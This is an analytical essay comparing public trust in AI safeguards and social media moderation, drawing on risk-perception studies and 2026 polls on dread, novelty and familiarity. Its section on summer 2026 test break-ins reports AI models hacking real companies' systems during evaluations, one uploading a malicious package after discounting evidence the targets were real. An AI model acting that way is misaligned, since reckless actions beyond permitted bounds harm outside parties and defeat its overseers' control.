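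People don't treat AI as a single danger. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that people clearly distinguish abstract scenarios, such as a threat to human survival, from specific present problems, and take the present problems particularly seriously. Safeguards can do much more about some of these problems, such as disinformation, than about others, such as job losses. A high risk rating for "AI" could therefore come from a fear of unemployment, which an AI system wouldn't relieve by refusing harmful requests.

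The same problem affects social media. A person who worries about how much their friends reveal on Facebook may have no view on which posts Meta should demote. To compare moderation itself, researchers would need people to use the same scales to rate matching hazards, such as a chatbot that gives a teenager instructions for self-harm and a feed that recommends posts encouraging it. The entries in the Basel norms are only one or two words long, too short to make such distinctions.

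### Risks weighed against benefits

People also consider a technology's benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts weighed AI's risks against its benefits. Each participant saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was good or bad overall. The study used rating scales in the psychometric tradition but did not measure dread or unknown risk.

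Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. The averages were:

| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

They then estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their ratings of overall value. As equations, with rounded figures, the results are:

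public: value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

In judging value, the public weighted benefit about twice as heavily as risk, and the experts weighted it about three times as heavily. If perceived risk rises by ten points and benefit stays the same, value falls by 3.6 points for the public and 2 points for the experts.

The public seems to have a lower opinion of AI than the experts do because it sees more risk and less benefit in the same statements, not because it gives risk more weight. Putting the public's average ratings into the public's equation gives a value of about −20, and the experts' equation gives almost the same result. Expertise may not fully explain the difference in perceived risk and benefit, because the experts were also younger and mostly men, and Brauner and colleagues recruited them through academic contacts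 and published email addresses.

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. Gabbiadini (2024) likewise found that perceptions of AI's social value and social risk were opposed. But something can be both very useful and very dangerous, as some powerful drugs are.

A common explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of something by how they feel about it. Someone who likes ChatGPT will find it useful and think it safe. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people's judgments of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed when they had little time to think. Telling people about a technology's benefits could also change how risky they thought it was, even when they had learned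 nothing new about the risk.

Brauner and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Each participant rated a different random set of statements, and someone who drew many grim ones would report high risk and low benefit even without using the affect heuristic. But the random draw can't easily explain the weaker correlation among experts, because they drew from the same 71 statements. If the heuristic does apply to moderation, a person who enjoys Instagram and has never tried Claude might think Instagram's moderation is safer than Claude's safeguards for that reason alone.

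### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that averaging the ratings of each hazard makes the psychometric factors look more powerful than they are. Suppose that three people rate two hazards from 1 to 7:

| Person | Cycling: dread | Cycling: risk | Handguns: dread | Handguns: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
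| Average | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

When the ratings are averaged for each hazard, dread perfectly explains the differences in perceived risk between hazards. Within each hazard, however, Carla feels the most dread and sees the least risk. The averages can therefore explain why handguns seem riskier than cycling, but not why Ana and Carla disagree about how risky each one is.

Real data show a similar drop, though not a reversal. In the Basel norms, the nine scales explained 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk between hazards. In the Italian study, dread explained only about 22% of the variation between people in how risky they thought generative AI was, and about 7% for social media sharing. The Italian percentages are the squares of the correlations, 0.47 and 0.26. The comparison is rough because nine separate scales can explain more variation than one combined score can, and hazards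 as different as vaccination and nuclear energy leave more variation to explain.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) averaged the public's answers to each of the German survey's 71 statements. Risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in value between statements. When the same team later compared the 1,100 people with one another, risk and benefit explained 82% of the variation. That figure is probably also inflated, because each person's score was an average over 15 statements.

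How much Sjöberg's objection matters depends on the question. Averaged ratings are reasonable evidence on whether the public as a whole trusts AI safeguards less than feed moderation, because that question is about averages. They are a poor guide to whether reassuring a particular person who dreads AI would lead them to trust its safeguards.

The factors can also change from one hazard to another. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examines how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four hazards, dread, catastrophic impact and fatal consequences belonged to the dread factor, and lack of knowledge among the public and scientists belonged to unknown risk. But for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

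In the Basel norms, which cover 1,004 hazards instead of 30, Hussain and colleagues found that the standard division between dread and unknown risk only partly held. One factor dominated, and it combined dread with newness and poor understanding among those exposed. The second factor explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth.

The dread score in Carbone and colleagues' Italian study combines fear and fatality with control, voluntary exposure and the number of people exposed. People choose what to share on social media but may feel they have less say over what AI does. If generative AI scored worse on control and social media sharing scored worse on the number of people exposed, the two differences could cancel out and leave similar dread scores. Perceived control therefore needs to be tested separately from fear.

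### Trust as a cause or a symptom

A difference in perceived risk might not explain a difference in trust, because trust could instead affect how much risk people perceive. In research on gene technology around 2000, the psychologist Michael Siegrist argued that trust has this effect. Most people cannot assess gene technology themselves, so they rely on the companies and scientists who work with it. Those who trust these experts see more benefit and less risk, and are more willing to accept the technology. If the same is true of AI, people would see a developer's models as safer if they trusted the developer.

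In a 2005 study of British attitudes to genetically modified food, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon compared this account with an alternative, in which people's general attitude to a technology shapes both their trust in its regulators and their view of its risks. The alternative fitted the data better. If the same is true of AI, someone who dislikes it would distrust OpenAI and consider ChatGPT risky, without either judgement causing the other.

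One way to compare the accounts is to look at people whose general attitude is the same. Suppose that trust and perceived risk have a correlation of −0.5, and that liking AI has a correlation of 0.7 with trust and −0.7 with perceived risk. The standard formula for the correlation that remains when liking is constant gives:

(−0.5 − (0.7 × −0.7)) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) = −0.01 ÷ 0.51 = −0.02

Almost none of the original link remains, as the alternative account predicts. But this result can't prove that account. People may like AI because they trust its developers and think it is safe. If so, holding liking constant would remove part of a real effect of trust.

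Research on AI doesn't settle the question. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which linked trust and familiarity to lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks. That link is consistent with both accounts. There is also some evidence against explaining everything by a single attitude. In a survey of 433 adults, *Revalidation of the Cyber Fear and Paranoia Scale* identifies four factors in people's fears about technology. Concerns about AI and digital dependence form one factor, and distrust and awareness of technological risk form another. Fear of AI may therefore be more specific than a general distrust of technology, although the factors can still be related.

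An experiment could test whether trust in a developer affects perceived risk by changing that trust without telling people anything new about the developer's model. Researchers might show a random half of the participants that the company had honestly reported its finances, then ask everyone how risky its chatbot seemed. If the two halves gave different answers, trust in the company would have affected perceived risk. By contrast, a survey finding that the people who most dread AI also trust its developers least would fit either account.

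## Dread and the effect of alarming incidents

Dread might reduce trust in AI safeguards in three steps. People first come to associate AI with catastrophe through films, scientists' warnings or news of a model behaving dangerously. They then extend that fear from the powerful systems in those stories to the chatbots they use for recipes and homework. Finally, they decide that no safeguard is good enough, because any safeguard can fail and they imagine the consequences would be enormous. A parent who reasons this way would take little comfort from Claude Opus 4.5's 98.6% success rate in handling clear signs of self-harm, because they would think about the other 1.4%.

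Dread of AI may not lead people to distrust its safeguards. Someone may fear a future superintelligence and still regard ChatGPT as a reference tool that is sometimes wrong. Dread could also make people value safeguards more, since a person who believes a model could help build a weapon has good reason to want a filter that prevents it.

The chain can explain a difference in trust only if it is also weaker for feeds. Most harms that people blame on feeds, such as lost sleep, envy and angrier politics, build up gradually across millions of users without a single disaster. But people dread some feed harms too. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and other sites. Her father spoke publicly about it in January 2019, and within weeks Instagram announced a ban on graphic images of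 self-harm.

### Signal events and social amplification

One death changed Instagram's rules because many parents took it as a warning about their own children. Slovic's 1987 article used the term "signal value" for this power of an event to alarm people by what it suggests about future risk. A train crash that kills dozens may cause little lasting alarm, because people think they understand trains and expect the next journey to be as safe as the last. They can be much more alarmed by a small accident at a nuclear reactor, because they wonder what else the engineers have missed. Slovic's main example, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation, higher costs and stronger public opposition for the whole American nuclear industry.

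Whether an event becomes a signal also depends on who passes on the news. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Jeanne Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk. Journalists, scientists, government agencies, campaigners and friends each choose which parts of a story to repeat, and their choices can increase or reduce the alarm. People then act on the version that reaches them, and their actions have further effects. In the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died from the radiation. More than 100,000 others queued for checks, hotels elsewhere turned away the city's residents, and buyers avoided the region's produce. By contrast, radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year but gets little publicity.

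The framework is easier to apply after an event than before it, because the public's panic or indifference can itself be taken as evidence that someone amplified the risk or played it down. To test the framework, researchers need to measure the coverage and the harm separately from the public's reaction.

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that make it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 even the leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Social media companies, by contrast, have generally played down the harm their feeds do. The public may therefore hear a more alarming account of AI than of feeds, even where the harm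 is similar.

### What catastrophic warnings change

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such warnings affect people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about AI's present problems or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

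Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The second and third experiments measured likelihood and impact separately because the first experiment's question about capability did not distinguish between them. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

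| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
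| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether the warnings also distracted people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as some critics fear. They found no consistent evidence of such distraction. The only result that clearly suggested it, the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment.

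The same results are relevant to the dread hypothesis, which predicts the opposite of distraction. If fear of catastrophe spreads to everyday AI, headlines about extinction should also make people more worried about ordinary harms. In the first experiment they did, but the effect was small, equivalent to 18 in every 100 people moving up one point on a five-point scale. It was nearly two-thirds as large as the effect on worry about catastrophe. In the third experiment, the effect on worry about ordinary harms was smaller and not statistically reliable. In a factor analysis, Hoes and Gilardi also found that people's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors. Fear of catastrophe may therefore spread only a little to everyday AI.

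Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but none was trust in a chatbot or its safeguards, so the last step of the chain remains untested. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for months of news. Repeated coverage could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it.

Warnings might also affect institutions more than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against simple distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of catastrophe influences funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also suggests that describing AI as an agent with a mind may make speculative dangers more vivid, but researchers still need to test this.

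### Fear of extinction and fear of nearer harms

Even without seeing any warnings, participants in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, which is odd if they took the threat to humanity literally. Perhaps they rated immediate harms so high on the ten-point scale that they couldn't rate existential harms much higher.

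More recent polls found widespread concern about extinction, but greater concern about other harms. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In a June survey by the UK's official statistics agency, ONS (2026), 81% of adults mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake as a negative impact of AI, 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent and 63% mentioned cybercrime.

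Messages about nearer harms are also better at persuading people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and they wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, not what frightens people most. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. If so, a message could score badly because people dread its subject.

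Their other evidence suggests that the ranking depends on the question. They cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People express similar concern about all three dangers when asked about each in turn, but extinction comes last when they have to choose between messages. People may also worry more about other people's jobs than their own. An earlier YouGov survey found that only 28% of American workers were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

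More immediate harms can also inspire dread. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through prominent open letters and an international summit on AI safety. They rose only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots, some of which led to lawsuits. Reports of individual deaths seem to have worked as a signal event, while experts' warnings about risks to humanity had not. But this makes dread a less convincing explanation of any gap in trust between AI and social media, because parents also fear that social media feeds could lead to a child's suicide, and that fear could lower trust in both.

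### The break-ins during tests

The events of summer 2026 were closer to the traditional fear of AI escaping human control. Four times, Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems while Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed the incidents between 30 July and 9 September and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

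Meta and Google confirmed similar failures in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These incidents resemble Slovic's reactor accident more than his train crash. People may infer from them that if developers cannot keep today's models inside a test, a more capable model might escape and do far more harm. The public also has little experience to help it judge whether such an accident is isolated or a sign of a wider problem.

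The break-ins are less closely linked to everyday safeguards. They came from a badly configured test and from models that misjudged where they were, and neither problem shows whether ChatGPT will withhold self-harm instructions from a teenager. Some people will still reason that a company careless with its tests is also careless with its everyday safeguards. Others may give Anthropic credit for publishing its failures.

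### Polls before and after

If the break-ins worked as a signal, concern about AI should have risen after July. In February 2026, Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In late September, the figure was 64% in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, which Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports. Taken alone, the two figures suggest that the incidents made almost no difference. Other polls from 2026 show why that conclusion would be hasty:

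| Pollster | When people answered | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% |
| Pew | February | 63% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% |

The break-ins cannot explain the 12-point spread among the first four polls, because all four were conducted before the first disclosure. Fox News surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, and it asked about the use of AI, whereas AP-NORC asked about its development. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the January figure.

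The two YouGov results, three weeks apart, show how much the answer options may matter. In the first poll, 71% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 2% "too slowly", which adds up to 100% (YouGov, 2026). In the second, the figures were 65%, 22% and 1% (YouGov, 2026). The missing 12% were probably unsure, which suggests that only the second poll offered that option. Among those who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% (65 out of 88) said "too fast", which is three points higher than in the first poll rather than six points lower.

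Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Even if Pew's 63% were exactly right and the two questions were equivalent, the true change could range from a fall of about two points to a rise of about four.

The question also measures dread only roughly. Someone who thought in February that AI was moving slightly too fast and was terrified by September would have given the same answer both times. People may also have different dangers in mind. RealClearPolling describes a poll in which 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many gave the same priority to protecting workers.

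Other polls did point to a rise in alarm in September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered a survey taken between 18 and 21 September. Repeating one pollster's question gives better evidence of change than comparing different questions from two pollsters. But even a well-measured rise could have more than one cause, because industry leaders were also issuing warnings that month. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked its poll to those warnings and not to the break-ins.

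The overall share of people who say AI is moving too fast has held steady, but the political divide may also be growing. In YouGov's two polls, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say this, by nine points and then by five. In the AP-NORC poll the difference was 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Comparing the parties within each poll removes some of the effect of wording, since members of both answered the same question. The gap between liberals and conservatives has also widened over a longer period. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

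The Kaspersons' framework suggests a plausible reason, which is that Republicans who follow Trump heard that slowing down would help China, while many Democrats heard the warnings without that reply. If so, the reaction depended at least as much on who was talking about AI as on what the models had done.

### How much of the gap dread can explain

The clearest gap between social media and AI, the difference of at least 13 points in willingness to leave content policies to the companies, dates from October 2024. The break-ins came almost two years later, so they can't have caused it. An older, more general dread of AI might have contributed, but the Italian workers in Carbone and colleagues' survey dreaded generative AI and sharing information on social media about equally. Unless the wider public differs much from that sample, dread probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

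AI did as well as social media or better on most questions about trust itself, so there is no shortfall in trust for dread to explain. Trust in AI also has not clearly fallen as fear of it has grown. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers the same poll, reports that 21% trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as the year before. This question was about information rather than safeguards, but if growing fear made people doubt chatbots in general, trust in their information should have fallen.

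Dread may have more influence on who people want to oversee the safeguards. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People who support such standards out of fear can still want the models to refuse dangerous requests, as long as someone other than the developer checks that they do.

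## Novelty and familiarity

In Carbone and colleagues' Italian survey, generative AI and social media differed more clearly on unknown risk, meaning how new and poorly understood a hazard seems, than on dread. If people distrust generative AI because it is new, their distrust should fade as more of them use it, and users should be less worried than non-users. People should also have felt a similar distrust of social media feeds when those were new, and have come to trust them more since.

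### Rising use, steady concern

Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Between the two surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do. The new wording should exclude people who tried one once and stopped, so the real rise is probably at least as large. Over the same period, the share of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots fell from 28% to 13%.

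Changes in expectations of harm are harder to determine. In 2026, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, but Pew had not asked that question before. In 2024, it asked about AI's effect on the United States, and 17% expected a positive one, according to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025). The two positive figures are close, but they come from different questions.

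Since 2021, Pew has also asked, in the same words each time, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the answers (Pew Research Center, 2026) with Gottfried and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT use.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
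| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the following summer, when fewer than one in five adults had used it. Novelty could explain that rise, but it is a poor explanation for why concern has stayed the same since then, even though use has more than doubled.

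The flat trend in concern is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because most of the population did not start using chatbots in these years. Suppose that starting to use a chatbot makes a person 10 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned. A 16-point rise in use would then lower overall concern by only 1.6 points (0.16 × 10), which is less than the 2026 survey's margin of error of 1.8 points. The figures are therefore evidence against a large calming effect but not a small one, and other events that raised concern at the same time could have hidden even a large effect.

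On some other repeated questions, opinion became more negative. TechSpot (2026), citing Pew's data, reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% over the same period.

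Quinnipiac also asked whether the people leading AI development represented respondents' interests. The share who said they didn't know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%, while the share who answered no rose from 37% to 47%. Only 5% answered yes in each year. So as more Americans formed a view of the people behind AI, that view was mostly unfavourable.

The best evidence for the novelty explanation comes from Gallup. The *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 31%, while the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose by ten points, also to 31%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who see more harm than good is back up to 39% and the share who trust businesses is down to 27%, even though more people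 than in 2024 described themselves as knowledgeable about AI. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in the last year, so familiarity may have calmed people a little until worries about work outweighed it.

### Users and non-users

Comparing users with non-users at a single point in time avoids some of this difficulty, because the news is the same for both groups. In Pew's 2025 survey on health information, frequent chatbot users rated the accuracy of chatbots much higher than infrequent users did. But the same was true of social media, which can hardly be new to most Americans, so such a gap can arise without fading novelty. People may use a source more often because they already trust it.

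This kind of selection can create a large gap between users and non-users without changing anyone's mind. If 50 of 100 people worry about AI, and 15 of the worried and 30 of the others start using a chatbot, then a third of users are worried (15 of 45), compared with 64% of non-users (35 of 55). The overall share of worried people is still 50%, so a pollster would find that gap but no change nationally.

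Non-users' explanations suggest that selection occurs. Gottfried and colleagues found that 54% of them gave concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using chatbots, while 29% said they didn't know how to use one. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) reports a similar pattern in British government surveys of about 9,000 people in 2023 and 2024. Women's views of the risk AI posed to society were among the strongest predictors of whether they used generative AI, and these views predicted use better for women than for men.

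Stephany and Duszynski also matched demographically similar people across the two years. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with larger increases in use, especially among women. They interpret this as a sign that worry keeps people from using AI. Because the surveys questioned different people each year, some of the optimism could have come from using AI rather than leading to it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give a chatbot to a random half of a group for several months and compare the two halves' trust.

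Gottfried and colleagues compared people's expectations of harm by how much they had heard about AI, but not by whether they used it. Of those who had heard a lot, 39% expected a negative effect on society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were also more likely to expect a positive effect (20% to 13%) and less likely to be unsure (8% to 16%). Familiarity seems to go with more hope and firmer opinions, but only slightly less worry.

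### Young adults

If use reduced worry, young adults should be among the least worried Americans. Gottfried and colleagues' results show the opposite:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect negative effect on society | Expect positive effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |
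| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% | 19% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 16% | 11% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

Adults under 30 and upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate, but the shares who expect harm to society differ by 15 percentage points. Expected personal benefit may matter more than use. In the same survey, 34% of upper-income adults expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 20% of adults under 30.

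Young adults have also become more negative about AI as it has become more familiar. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In the last year of that period, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Marco Marabelli, a professor of information systems at Bentley University, attributes young people's distrust to fear for their careers and concern about the electricity and water that data centres use. The share of young adults expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points in a year, which supports the first reason. Neither reason has much to do with what a chatbot refuses to say, and people can learn more about both as AI becomes familiar.

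Young people can expect AI to make society worse and still trust its answers more than older people do. In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey, trust in generative AI for political news was 17 points higher among 18- to 24-year-olds than among people aged 55 and over. For social media the difference was 19 points (41% against 22%). Growing up with a technology is probably not the main cause, because the two gaps are similar and nobody aged 18 to 24 in 2024 had grown up with ChatGPT. Younger people also trusted search engines more, by nine points, so part of the gap may reflect a general ease with digital sources.

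### When feeds were new

Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006. It gathered friends' updates in one place, so members no longer had to visit each friend's page to see them. Critics called it "creepy", and within days more than 500,000 of Facebook's 9.5 million members had signed a petition against it, according to NetFamilyNews' *Facebook flap* (2006).

The protest was about exposure. In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2008) argued that members were disturbed by feeling exposed and invaded, even though people could already find the same information with some effort. In The Nation's *About Facebook*, boyd explained that information is private "because the knowing is limited and controlled". The protesters weren't objecting to Facebook removing or demoting posts, so the episode is only a loose precedent for distrust of AI safeguards.

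The protest faded. *Facebook Stalking* (2008), a blog post written two years later, recalls that people got used to the News Feed and that it had become hard to imagine Facebook without it. Familiarity wasn't the only reason the protest faded, because Facebook had also responded with new privacy controls. Members had protested through Facebook, so many were using the site while they objected to the feed. The end of the protest is good evidence that they accepted the feed, but weak evidence about whether they trusted the company.

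By 2018 social media feeds were no longer new, and people judged them partly by their purpose. In a Pew survey on algorithms that year, 75% of American social media users found it acceptable for platforms to use data about them to recommend local events, but only 37% accepted its use to show them messages from political campaigns. Recommender systems were equally familiar in both uses, so novelty can't explain the difference.

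Suspicion of feed moderation has since grown. In Pew's surveys, more Americans suspected social media sites of political censorship when the News Feed was nearly 18 years old than when it was 13. Over time, people can grow used to moderation, but they can also accumulate grievances. Most people still kept using social media out of habit, because they valued it, or because they saw no good alternative.

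Chatbots may be following the same course. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a June 2026 CNN poll in which 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI developers to put their users' interests first. Many chatbot users must therefore doubt the companies behind them. A quarter of users also told Pew that they enjoyed using chatbots little or not at all. Some of them may need chatbots for their jobs, since 38% of employed adults use them at work.

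### Technologies that stopped being new

Twenty years is a short time over which to test whether familiarity reduces perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, covered a longer period by repeating Fischhoff and colleagues' 1978 study with the same 30 activities and technologies. They collected ratings online from 75 American adults in August 2013. The original participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, so some of the differences between the two sets of results may come from who took part.

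Most of the 30 items were rated less "unknown" than before. On a scale from 1 (new) to 7 (old), the average rose from 4.41 to 5.33. People also thought that scientists and those exposed to the risks understood them better than before. Average dread, however, barely changed, at 2.84 compared with 2.85.

Nuclear power shows that people can still dread a technology after its risks come to seem less unknown. In 1978 it stood far above most other items on unknown risk, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth. Participants still gave it the highest rating for dread and the second-highest for overall risk, after handguns, and wanted it to be about two and a half times safer. They also rated its risks as the newest of the 30 items, more than 50 years after the first American nuclear power station opened, so it ranked lower on unknown risk mainly because people thought its risks were better understood.

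Risks can also come to seem less familiar as they age. Ratings of vaccinations and of school and college football rose on both unknown risk and dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the public had learned from news about concussion how much doctors still didn't know about head injuries, while loud public arguments had made vaccines seem less certain than the science justified. Similar causes could explain why people grew more suspicious of feeds over time.

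The biggest change was in people's willingness to accept the risks. In 1978, participants said in 50% of their judgements that an item should be safer, and in 40% that its risk was acceptable. In 2013 the figures were 26% and 66%. The ranking of items by risk changed much less, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Greater familiarity may have made people more accepting, but many of the technologies had also become safer, and the study can't separate the two causes. For example, pesticides and spray cans seemed less unknown after governments had tightened the rules on them.

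Fox-Glassman and Weber's statistical models gave conflicting results on whether newness itself makes a hazard seem riskier. Newer items seemed riskier when they held the other eight ratings constant, but less familiar items seemed safer when they combined all nine ratings into two factors. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the study had only 30 items and several of its scales overlapped. The effect seems weak for generative AI, since how unknown the Italian workers found it had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was.

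### New technologies and government

Novelty could still affect whom people want in charge. The Reuters Institute suggested this explanation when it found people less willing to leave content policies to AI companies than to social media companies. If novelty is the reason, support for government rules on AI should weaken as chatbots become ordinary.

American opinion has not moved that way so far. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% in the year to March 2026, while AI use was growing. This is only indirect evidence, because people can want more regulation and still prefer that companies write the content policies.

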